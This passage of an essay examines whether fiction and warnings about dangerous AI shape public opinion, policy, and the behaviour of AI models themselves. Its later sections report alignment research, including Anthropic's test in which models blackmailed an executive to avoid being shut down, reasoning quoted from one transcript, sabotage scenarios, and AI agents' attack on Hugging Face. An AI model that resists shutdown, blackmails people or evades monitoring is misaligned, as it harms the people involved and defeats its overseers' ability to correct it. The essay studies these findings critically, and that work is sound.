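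Nobody knows how long the worry lasts. Hoes and Gilardi, like Hou and colleagues, measured reactions straight after reading, when an effect is likely to be strongest. Appel and colleagues followed up after two weeks, but the lasting effect was a clearer idea of robots, not a new opinion of them. Some of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured lasted a month, but they used conversations full of arguments, which are a stronger treatment than five headlines, so the effect of headlines may well fade faster.

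None of these experiments measures the influence of a lifetime of stories. If four in five Americans had already seen a film like *The Terminator* by 2016, most people in the control groups probably had too, and researchers were testing the effect of one more story. The accumulated effect could be much larger than a quarter of a step. It could also be small, if people keep what they see in films separate from what they believe about real machines. Measuring it would require people who had never come across a robot story, and they are probably rare.

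The effect of leaders' warnings is just as uncertain, but much easier to study. None of these experiments compared a warning from the head of an AI company with the same warning from somebody else, so they can't show whether the leader's name makes people more worried or more suspicious. Comparing polls from before and after Amodei's September essay wouldn't settle it either, because the attack on Hugging Face and other leaders' public reactions could also explain a change in opinion. A better test would give randomly chosen people the same few paragraphs, signed by Amodei for some and by a university professor for others, and ask their views on AI right after reading and again a month later.

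## Have the warnings influenced law and policy?

Research on public opinion doesn't settle whether the warnings changed any laws, because a government can act on a warning that most voters have never heard of or ignore one that most of them believe. The answer depends on individual decisions, in which a story may have had one of three roles. It was *decoration* if officials quoted it but would have decided the same thing without it. It was a *prompt* if it led somebody with power to ask a question or act sooner, although the reasons for the decision came from elsewhere. It was a *cause* if nobody would have made the decision without it.

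### The European Parliament's robot resolution

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose laws on robots, according to Parliament's online record, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution itself, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), begins its list of reasons with fiction. It says people have fantasised about intelligent machines "from Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's Monster to the classical myth of Pygmalion", and also cites Prague's golem and Karel Čapek's robot. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), written for technology lawyers, joked that one couldn't be sure which century had inspired the legislator.

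The draft's opening doesn't use any of these stories as a warning, and Frankenstein's monster seems to be there as decoration. The serious reasons come later and are mostly about the market and the courts. Robot sales had risen by 29 per cent in 2014, and members worried that a person hurt by a machine that had learned from its own experience might have nobody to sue. According to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study of the draft, the legal affairs committee had set up a working group on such questions in 2015.

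The resolution makes a little more use of Asimov's laws. It prints all of them in a footnote and says they apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code. That reading is sensible, but it means the laws add little, because manufacturers already had a duty not to sell machines that injure people.

If fiction influenced any of Parliament's requests, the most likely one is its request that the Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. This request drew the most criticism, and in 2018 more than 150 experts objected in an open letter that it rested partly on a picture of robots distorted by science fiction. They may have been right about some members, but a lawyer deciding who should pay for a robot's mistakes could easily have got the idea from company law,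 which already treats companies as persons so that people can sue them. In the same resolution, Parliament also stated that, for now at least, responsibility must lie with a human.

| Request in 2017 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Electronic personhood | Parliament itself rejected the idea in 2020, when it stated that AI systems have no legal personality |
| A directive on liability | The Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 |
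| A register of advanced robots | The AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems |
| A "black box" to record a robot's decisions | The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs |
| Human control at all times | The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems |
| A European agency for robotics and AI | The Commission set up an AI Office inside its own administration |

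The similarities in the table don't prove that the AI Act took these ideas from the resolution. Aircraft have carried recorders for decades, and almost anyone regulating a dangerous machine would ask for human oversight. The Act also covers software, while the resolution's proposed definition of a smart robot requires some kind of physical body, which would leave out a chatbot.

The liability proposal is the most direct descendant, and it failed for reasons that had little to do with stories. It would have let courts presume a causal link between an AI system and the damage, and order companies to disclose evidence, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In May 2025 one parliamentary committee called it premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* mentions pressure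 from large technology companies after the 2024 American election, but adds that the proposal had always been on shaky ground. A revised directive on defective products, which also covers software, did become law in 2024.

### Two films at Camp David

The best example of a warning that prompted policy is the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes what followed. A few days later, in a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.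 Fifteen months of studies and meetings led to NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications, which Reagan signed in September 1984.

Reagan probably wouldn't have asked that question that week without the film, but he got that answer because specialists already knew about the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written about the weaknesses of networked computers in 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him. The warning therefore passed from an expert to the film and then to the president, who asked other experts about it. Reagan's directive replaced one on protecting communications that Jimmy Carter had issued in 1977. A new directive might well have come without the film, though perhaps later.

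The directive also addressed only part of the film's warning. Reagan's officials dealt with the risk of someone breaking into a computer, as the teenager in *WarGames* does, but not with the risk of the computer itself taking over. The film's computer is an artificial mind that can't tell a game from a war, much like the machine Wiener had worried about.

In 1984 a House committee's report on the first federal law against computer crime cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do. But in the summer of 1983 the FBI had caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress learned of the film and the real case within months of each other, and nobody can say how it would have reacted to only one of them.

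Forty years after Reagan, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is an AI system called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't been worried before the film, it gave him plenty more to worry about.

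The film may have made Biden keener to act, but it didn't start the White House's work on AI. He had met the heads of AI companies in May and outside experts in June, before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. By 21 July the White House had announced that it was preparing an executive order. Reed also listed other things that had impressed the president, such as fake images and cloned voices.

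The order required companies to tell the government about the training of very large models and to share safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute that Biden's administration had set up survived under a new name that omits the word "safety".

### Frankenstein in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In an older dispute, a politician openly used the Frankenstein story to warn about genetic research. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one organism to another. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, warned that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or even a monster, and asked whether this was the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream. That July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, and later extended it.

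Vellucci had reasons besides Frankenstein to worry about the research. Leading geneticists had asked their colleagues to suspend some of these experiments in 1974, and several Harvard biologists opposed the new laboratory. He had also been quarrelling with Harvard for years. Frankenstein probably helped him get attention, and may have drawn more people to the council chamber, but the scientists' own doubts gave the city grounds to act.

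Cambridge appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal government required. In February the council turned the recommendation into a local law, which dealt with containment and monitoring. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. A frightening story had helped to open the debate but did not decide its outcome. The Cambridge case is reassuring in that respect, but it depended on the council giving the board time to learn the subject.

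### The campaign that avoided science fiction

No researcher followed the people involved in these cases while they worked, but Charli Carpenter did so with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. For her 2016 study, she interviewed leading campaigners at length and attended their main events. She did this because scholars often linked popular culture to policy but seldom tested the link by observation. *The SkyNet factor* (2014), which she wrote for Good Authority, had already described much of what she saw.

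By her account, the concern began with real military robots. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. In 2009 he and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose mission statement doesn't mention science fiction. Established disarmament organisations turned down the academics' requests for help. Journalists had been illustrating the subject with the Terminator since at least 2007, and the organisations feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of exploiting Hollywood fears. The campaign started only in April 2013, about six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

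Once the campaign had started, critics made that accusation, and the campaigners used the name "killer robots" partly as a defence. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared this to advice from Tyrion Lannister in *Game of Thrones*, who turns an insult into armour. He thought it was better to mention science fiction once and move on than to leave everyone in the room thinking about it. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In documents for governments, campaigners wrote about "meaningful human control" and the laws of war. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner bring up *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the debate. But Nils Melzer, one of the invited experts, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*, then promised an objective view that wouldn't demonise the weapons.

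If Carpenter is right, science fiction had first deterred the organisations that the scientists needed, and later influenced the campaign's language but didn't drive the campaign. The *Terminator* films may therefore have delayed a campaign against the sort of machine they warn about.

Her evidence has a weakness, because campaigners had every reason to tell her that films hadn't influenced them when their opponents were claiming the opposite. They also didn't avoid science fiction as strictly as her account suggests. Her references include two 2014 articles by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter says that news editors usually choose such headlines, but Wareham's articles appeared on the websites of the campaign and its leader, Human Rights Watch. The early refusals are stronger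 evidence, because the organisations passed up several years of work on an issue they later took up, though their reasons for refusing also come from interviews.

Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives the films more weight. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him as being "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He wonders whether people would fear these weapons if the films didn't exist. Scharre and Carpenter are partly talking about different things, since a film can influence a debate that it didn't start. Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, blames the media and independent bloggers for most of the references. She also notes that joking about robots can ease discussion between people who disagree about a deadly serious subject.

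Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, suspects that people were already uneasy about machines deciding to kill and picked the stories that matched, rather than becoming uneasy because of the stories. Killer robots on screen vary a good deal, and some are on our side, so it is odd that only the uprising became the standard reference.

The campaign got its subject onto the United Nations' agenda within about a year, but by 2025 it had still not won a treaty.

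### Do rival stories shape national policies?

Some scholars use "story" more broadly, for any shared account of where a technology is heading. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three such accounts of AI risk, using one text for each: a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warning about extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised people. It examines each text's assumptions about the future, society, science and people's power to change course.

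They conclude that all three present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, whether that is a global off-switch for AI, free markets or control by communities. They find similar thinking in government policy. Biden's order, for instance, used the amount of computation that went into a model as a sign of danger, while Trump's order of January 2025 treated AI as a race that America had to win. They also discuss the European Union, Britain, Brazil, Russia and China.

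This is a useful description of the arguments, but weak evidence of influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other way, and that finding out would take interviews. The MIRI text they analyse dates from 2025, so it can't have influenced a 2023 order, although the ideas in it are much older. Biden's officials may also have measured computation simply because it is easy to measure.

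Almost any policy would count as determinist under their test. They see determinism even in the European AI Act, because it sorts systems by risk in advance. But people who warn that "this will end badly unless we stop" are making a conditional forecast, and they plainly believe that the outcome can change.

Andreessen's manifesto contains one clear use of fiction. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he dismisses people who worry about technology by associating them with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Critics of the killer-robots campaign had done the same.

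### Governments in 2026

The warnings of 2026 came from people who ran or worked for the leading AI companies, so governments could hardly dismiss their fears as coming from films. On September 29, after the president had called fear of AI a hoax, his administration released an executive order and an agreement with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

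A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold regular talks about AI, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

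The name of these agreements could mislead readers of Bostrom, because "super intelligence" here means AI in general, not the superintelligence he wrote about. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The American statement announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the Chinese statement called an "AI Dialogue".

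The six companies in the accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to deadlines at a meeting with US officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

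The people who gave the warnings had asked for more. Amodei wanted compulsory testing. By November the government instead had a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies screen new models, and Trump had signed orders to limit regulation by the states, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. The auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed, though it is easier to hide information from an auditor who visits than from one who works in the building. The talks with China could lead to the international effort that the employees' July letter called for, but the talks' announced purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. None of the December deadlines slows development.

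### Was it the warnings or the incidents?

The attack on Hugging Face came between Amodei's second and third essays and shortly before the employees' letter, so timing alone can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the attack. But the wording of the commitments suggests that officials dealt mainly with what had already happened and much less with what the essays predicted. One purpose of the internal controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what the agents did. The channel with China is also for incidents.

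But without years of warnings about losing control of AI, officials might have treated the attack as an ordinary computer crime with an unusual culprit. Amodei's September essay also relied on the attack, so anyone it persuaded was responding to both the essay and the attack. And because the accord is voluntary, its terms had to suit the companies, including several whose leaders had given the warnings. The terms may therefore be better evidence of what those companies would accept than of what the government believed.

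A comparison with 2023 suggests that warnings and incidents have little effect on policy by themselves. In 2023 the heads of the AI companies warned about extinction, and Biden imposed legal duties on the companies even though no AI system had carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. In 2026 the warnings were more detailed and such an attack had taken place, yet Trump settled for voluntary promises. ChatGPT was new and startling in 2023, which may have helped Biden act, but the simplest explanation is that the two presidents disagreed about regulation before either heard the warnings.

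## Do stories about dangerous AI make AI systems behave worse?

Until recently, a warning about AI could influence only people. Chatbots are now trained on the novels, essays and news reports that contain such warnings, so a story about a machine that deceives its makers can also influence a real one. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that models behave worse because their training text describes AI behaving badly. If this is right, some of the people who warned about AI have slightly increased the danger. Researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis, with mixed results. The best-known version, that science fiction taught a chatbot to blackmail people, goes well beyond the evidence.

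### How text could shape behaviour

The supposed mechanism has four steps:

1. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next bit of text across an enormous collection of writing. To do this well, it has to pick up how different characters tend to act, and one of these characters is "an AI".
2. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on conversations in which a single character, a helpful assistant, answers a user.
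3. These conversations cover only some situations. In others, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI acts.
4. If that text was full of AIs that lie and resist being switched off, the model may do the same.

Anthropic calls the general idea the persona selection model. Roughly, a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. Post-training can't fully determine these traits, because many characters would give the same answers during training. For example, an honest assistant and one waiting for a chance to deceive could be equally helpful with a recipe.

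Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reproduced the third step on a small scale. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the job from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same crew, so the examples did not show which of the two should guide the choice. When new cases forced a choice between them, the earlier documents determined which one each copy usually followed. The first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

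But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that clearly favoured profit, the first copy followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to check them. The task was simple and invented, and the researchers ran most versions only once. Still, if a few clear examples can override good lessons from earlier text, they can presumably override bad ones too. Stories about AI should then matter most in situations that developers forgot to cover with such examples.

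### Changing what a model learns about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis more directly by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than the leading chatbots have. The first model learned from about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text, mostly from the web. The researchers used a blocklist to remove most text about AI from the second model's training data. The third and fourth models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, written by other AI models, about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

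The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

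| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best support for the hypothesis, because it suggests that the ordinary mixture of writing about AI made the model choose the bad option more often. But the filtered model had also learned very little about AI. It may have chosen the bad option less often because it hadn't learned why an AI might choose it, and Tice and colleagues describe the model as probably ignorant of such reasons.

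The third row is weak support. The bad examples raised the score by six percentage points on the questions they matched and didn't raise it on the rest. A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time, so a score of 51 per cent doesn't show a general preference for bad behaviour.

The good examples had a much larger effect, though the 9 per cent figure overstates it. There were about 2,800 documents for each matching question, so the model had in effect seen the answers. The 6 per cent figure for held-out questions is more convincing, although these questions had the same format and covered similar dangers. The experiment gives much better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do harm.

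### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, about two million conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The good examples still helped afterwards. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time on the matching questions, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

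The harm did not survive post-training. The model given bad examples then did better than the ordinary one, with or without that instruction. This doesn't fit the hypothesis well, since we would expect that model to remain the worst of the four. The researchers suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it, and they cite similar findings about toxic text. However, when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern yet.

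The safety examples used in post-training were also mostly about misuse and offensive content, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. If a company trained its model directly against deception, pretraining would have less influence on the model's behavior. These small models could only answer multiple-choice questions, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if they could act.

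### The blackmail test

The claim about science fiction comes from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. In its best-known scenario, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic designed the scenario to see whether pressure could produce such behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

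A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic's training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on unrelated tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which it had no tools such as email. They suggest that in the blackmail scenario, Claude treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as it expected an AI in such a story to act.

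Some evidence supports this explanation. Better safety training reduced the behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later training. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that safety training had improved a character called Claude more than it had improved the model's idea of AIs in general. But the model often misbehaved under the name Claude too, so the name explains only part of the problem.

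Kutasov and colleagues then say that the model "most likely" got its expectations about AIs from science fiction. To counter these, they used a model to write stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as a hundred novels, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These rates are for an experimental model, so they aren't comparable with the 96 per cent for Opus 4.

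When the researchers added about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents, blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell further, to between about one-third and three-quarters of the previous level. Many of the stories just showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a reasonable boundary. The researchers don't know whether such details matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

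### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

The Next Web's headline said that stories about dangerous AI did make AI systems behave worse, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) attributed a similar view to Anthropic. The company had encouraged this reading by saying it believed the source of the bad behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". But internet text also includes forum posts, news reports and research on AI safety. The Next Web's article was more careful than its headline, calling the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

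If the headline were true, a model trained without science fiction should blackmail people less. Neither study tested this. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used removed text about characters like HAL 9000, but it also removed news and research about AI, and flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text in all. Kutasov and colleagues didn't remove any fiction. Their test with different names shows that it matters which character the model is playing, but it doesn't show where the model's idea of that character came from.

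The success of the good stories also doesn't settle whether stories about dangerous AI cause misbehaviour, because good stories could reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause. Other remedies worked without any stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on chats in which it advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of these chats reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, as did 85 million tokens of practice on scenarios that closely resembled the test.

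The blackmail could have come from at least two other sources. One is writing about people. An employee who is about to lose his job and knows his boss's secret is a familiar plot in stories without AI. Models learn from a great deal of fiction of every kind. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Presumably very few of the fiction books were about AI.

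The other explanation is the goal in the test. In one transcript, the model writes that its job is to serve American interests, that it can't do this once it has been shut down, and that it should therefore use the affair against Kyle. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being turned off for the same reason. A model could reach this conclusion without copying a villain, but it could also have learned the argument from stories or from safety researchers, so we can't tell from the transcript which explanation is right.

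The closest thing to a direct test counts against the claim that stories about dangerous AI make AI systems behave worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment with a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples from Tice and colleagues, a second on the same amount of the bad examples, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety. On a version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples. But both did at least as well as the third copy, so the extra documents about misbehaving AIs had not made blackmail more likely.

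The other results also gave the hypothesis little support. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The gaps mostly disappeared on more realistic tests, and on one set of difficult moral questions the copy with bad examples did better than the copy with good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make the subject of good and bad behaviour more prominent. However, the experiment used only one model, and all three copies had already been through ordinary pretraining, including whatever science fiction it contained. It therefore shows the effect of adding more such text, but not how a model trained without any would behave.

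At least one outlet, Silicon Canals (2026), has since corrected its story, saying on 3 October that an earlier version had wrongly presented science fiction as a proven cause. It also warned against reading too much into the very low blackmail rates of newer Claude models, since later models may have seen descriptions of the test in their training text. Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had also trained on scenarios much like the test. Anthropic appears to suspect that science fiction played a part, but nobody has shown that it did.

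### Stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of stories, although its characters are all human. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

After this training, the researchers tested the model in ordinary chats about subjects such as medicine, cooking and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, but never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in about 1 per cent of conversations. The first model had learned to retaliate from fewer than 2 per cent of its training stories, and it did so in situations that weren't in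 them.

The model also picked up more from some characters than from others. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant later copied the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. The researchers swapped the two habits to check that bees weren't just easier to learn. When they instructed the model to be dismissive, it mostly copied the dismissive characters instead.

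If this also holds for fictional machines, the most frightening ones may not be the worst influence. A killer robot that never helps anybody has little in common with a chatbot. HAL is more like one, because he is polite and useful until he turns on the crew. A respectable human adviser who quietly takes revenge might be a worse influence than either, and filtering out stories about evil AI would not remove stories about him.

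Unlike most literature, though, these stories were short and nearly plotless, and the model learned them in a concentrated batch after all its other training. A novel is a tiny part of a pretraining collection that also contains many characters who behave differently. The experiment shows that a model can learn bad behaviour from stories, but it did not measure how much models have learned from stories written by people.

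### Should developers filter such text, add to it or leave it alone?

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention in 2025 to the possibility that stories about dangerous AI make AI systems behave worse. He wanted researchers to start by measuring the effect and comparing remedies on small models, and he wanted AI companies to act quickly if the tests confirmed it. He has also called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

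Filtering the training text reduced bad choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, and lowered scores on general ability tests by only about one percentage point. But a model trained without any information about how AI can go wrong would be of little use to people trying to prevent it. Filtering also made little difference when the researchers added good examples to the training text. There is a stronger case for removing a few specific things, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect monitoring.

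Adding good examples did much more than filtering in that experiment. It worked even when the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, so developers can try it without starting again. The benefit may not survive the much longer training that commercial models go through, and in OpenAI's test it mostly didn't. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught a small model compassion for animals with about 3,000 documents. They found that its advantage over a model taught with questions and answers disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. But Anthropic found that documents of this kind, followed by training on matching behaviour, worked better than the behavioural training alone at every scale it tested. Good examples seem to help most when later training supports them, so they can't make up for what that training leaves out.

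A third approach is to keep the bad examples but label them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker and trained a model on documents which said that AIs misbehave only where the marker appears. They then trained the model to give risky advice with the marker present, and tested it without the marker. It gave risky advice about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that hadn't learned what the marker meant. The method worked with a model of 120 billion parameters, but not reliably with a smaller one and a larger one. Telling the model during training that it was supposed to give bad advice worked better.

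The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that developers never properly worked out who the assistant was supposed to be, so the model filled the gap with whatever it had learned, including years of speculation about treacherous AI. nostalgebraist said developers should write a character who deserves trust, and then treat it accordingly. In a comment, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay, but not with the idea that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. He later worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so he may have changed his mind, or he may think that science fiction matters more than research papers.

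Developers can also leave the training text unchanged and improve post-training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing good traits in realistic situations, and report improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. If such results hold up, what a model learned from stories will matter less, because the model will fall back on it in fewer situations.

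None of this gives novelists or safety researchers much reason to stop writing. Some people who write about AI risk point out that a single piece is a tiny share of the training data, and that if such text does prove harmful, a company can remove it from its own data far more easily than it can persuade everyone to stop writing it. The study by Tice and colleagues supports the first point. Its bad examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as some 40,000 novels, and described the same situations as the test, yet they raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points.

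## Where have the stories misled the debate, and where have they helped?

Stories may affect the models that train on them, and they also affect how people reason about AI. Some people treat a film as evidence about real machines, while others make an equally bad mistake by dismissing a warning because it sounds like a film.

### Treating fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, now on the website Read the Sequences, describes how people treat fiction as evidence about AI. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people answered by naming the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films were true, but they would object that building a very clever AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had really happened and we could learn from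 it.

Yudkowsky once caught himself doing something similar. Somebody had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

His main point is that a novelist can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can say that the hero's weapon will be a sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent, but a novelist has to give the hero one of them. Each such choice adds a detail that makes the whole story less likely to come true.

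A film's whole plot can easily feel more likely than its first event alone, because every scene helps the viewer picture how it would happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a plot has five events: a company builds a machine far cleverer than people, the machine comes to see people as a threat, it gains control of nuclear weapons, it uses them, and the survivors fight an army of robots. If each event is 50 per cent likely once everything before it has happened, the chance of the first is 50 per cent, the chance of the first two is 25 per cent, and the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. A short label such as "the Terminator scenario" makes the mistake worse, because it hides how many separate claims there are to check.

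The 3 per cent is the chance of this particular plot, not of disaster in general, since the machine might do terrible harm without nuclear weapons or robots. If ten different disasters each had a 3 per cent chance, and no two could both happen, the chance of one happening would be 30 per cent.

Sceptics have applied the same multiplication to serious arguments about AI risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) cite a 2014 *Guardian* article by the roboticist Alan Winfield for the view that AI could threaten humanity's existence only if a long series of conditions were met. They answer that AI already does harm, which is true but has little to do with extinction. A better answer is that multiplying gives the right result only if every step is necessary and no other route leads to the same outcome. These conditions may not hold, so the person doing the multiplication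 has to show that they do.

Yudkowsky thinks that much of the damage happens earlier, when people choose what to ask. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which leaves out every future that nobody has filmed. Someone who asks whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one possibility out of an enormous number before anybody has given a reason to. He compares this to skipping 98 bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits are enough to single out one among about 300 billion billion billion.

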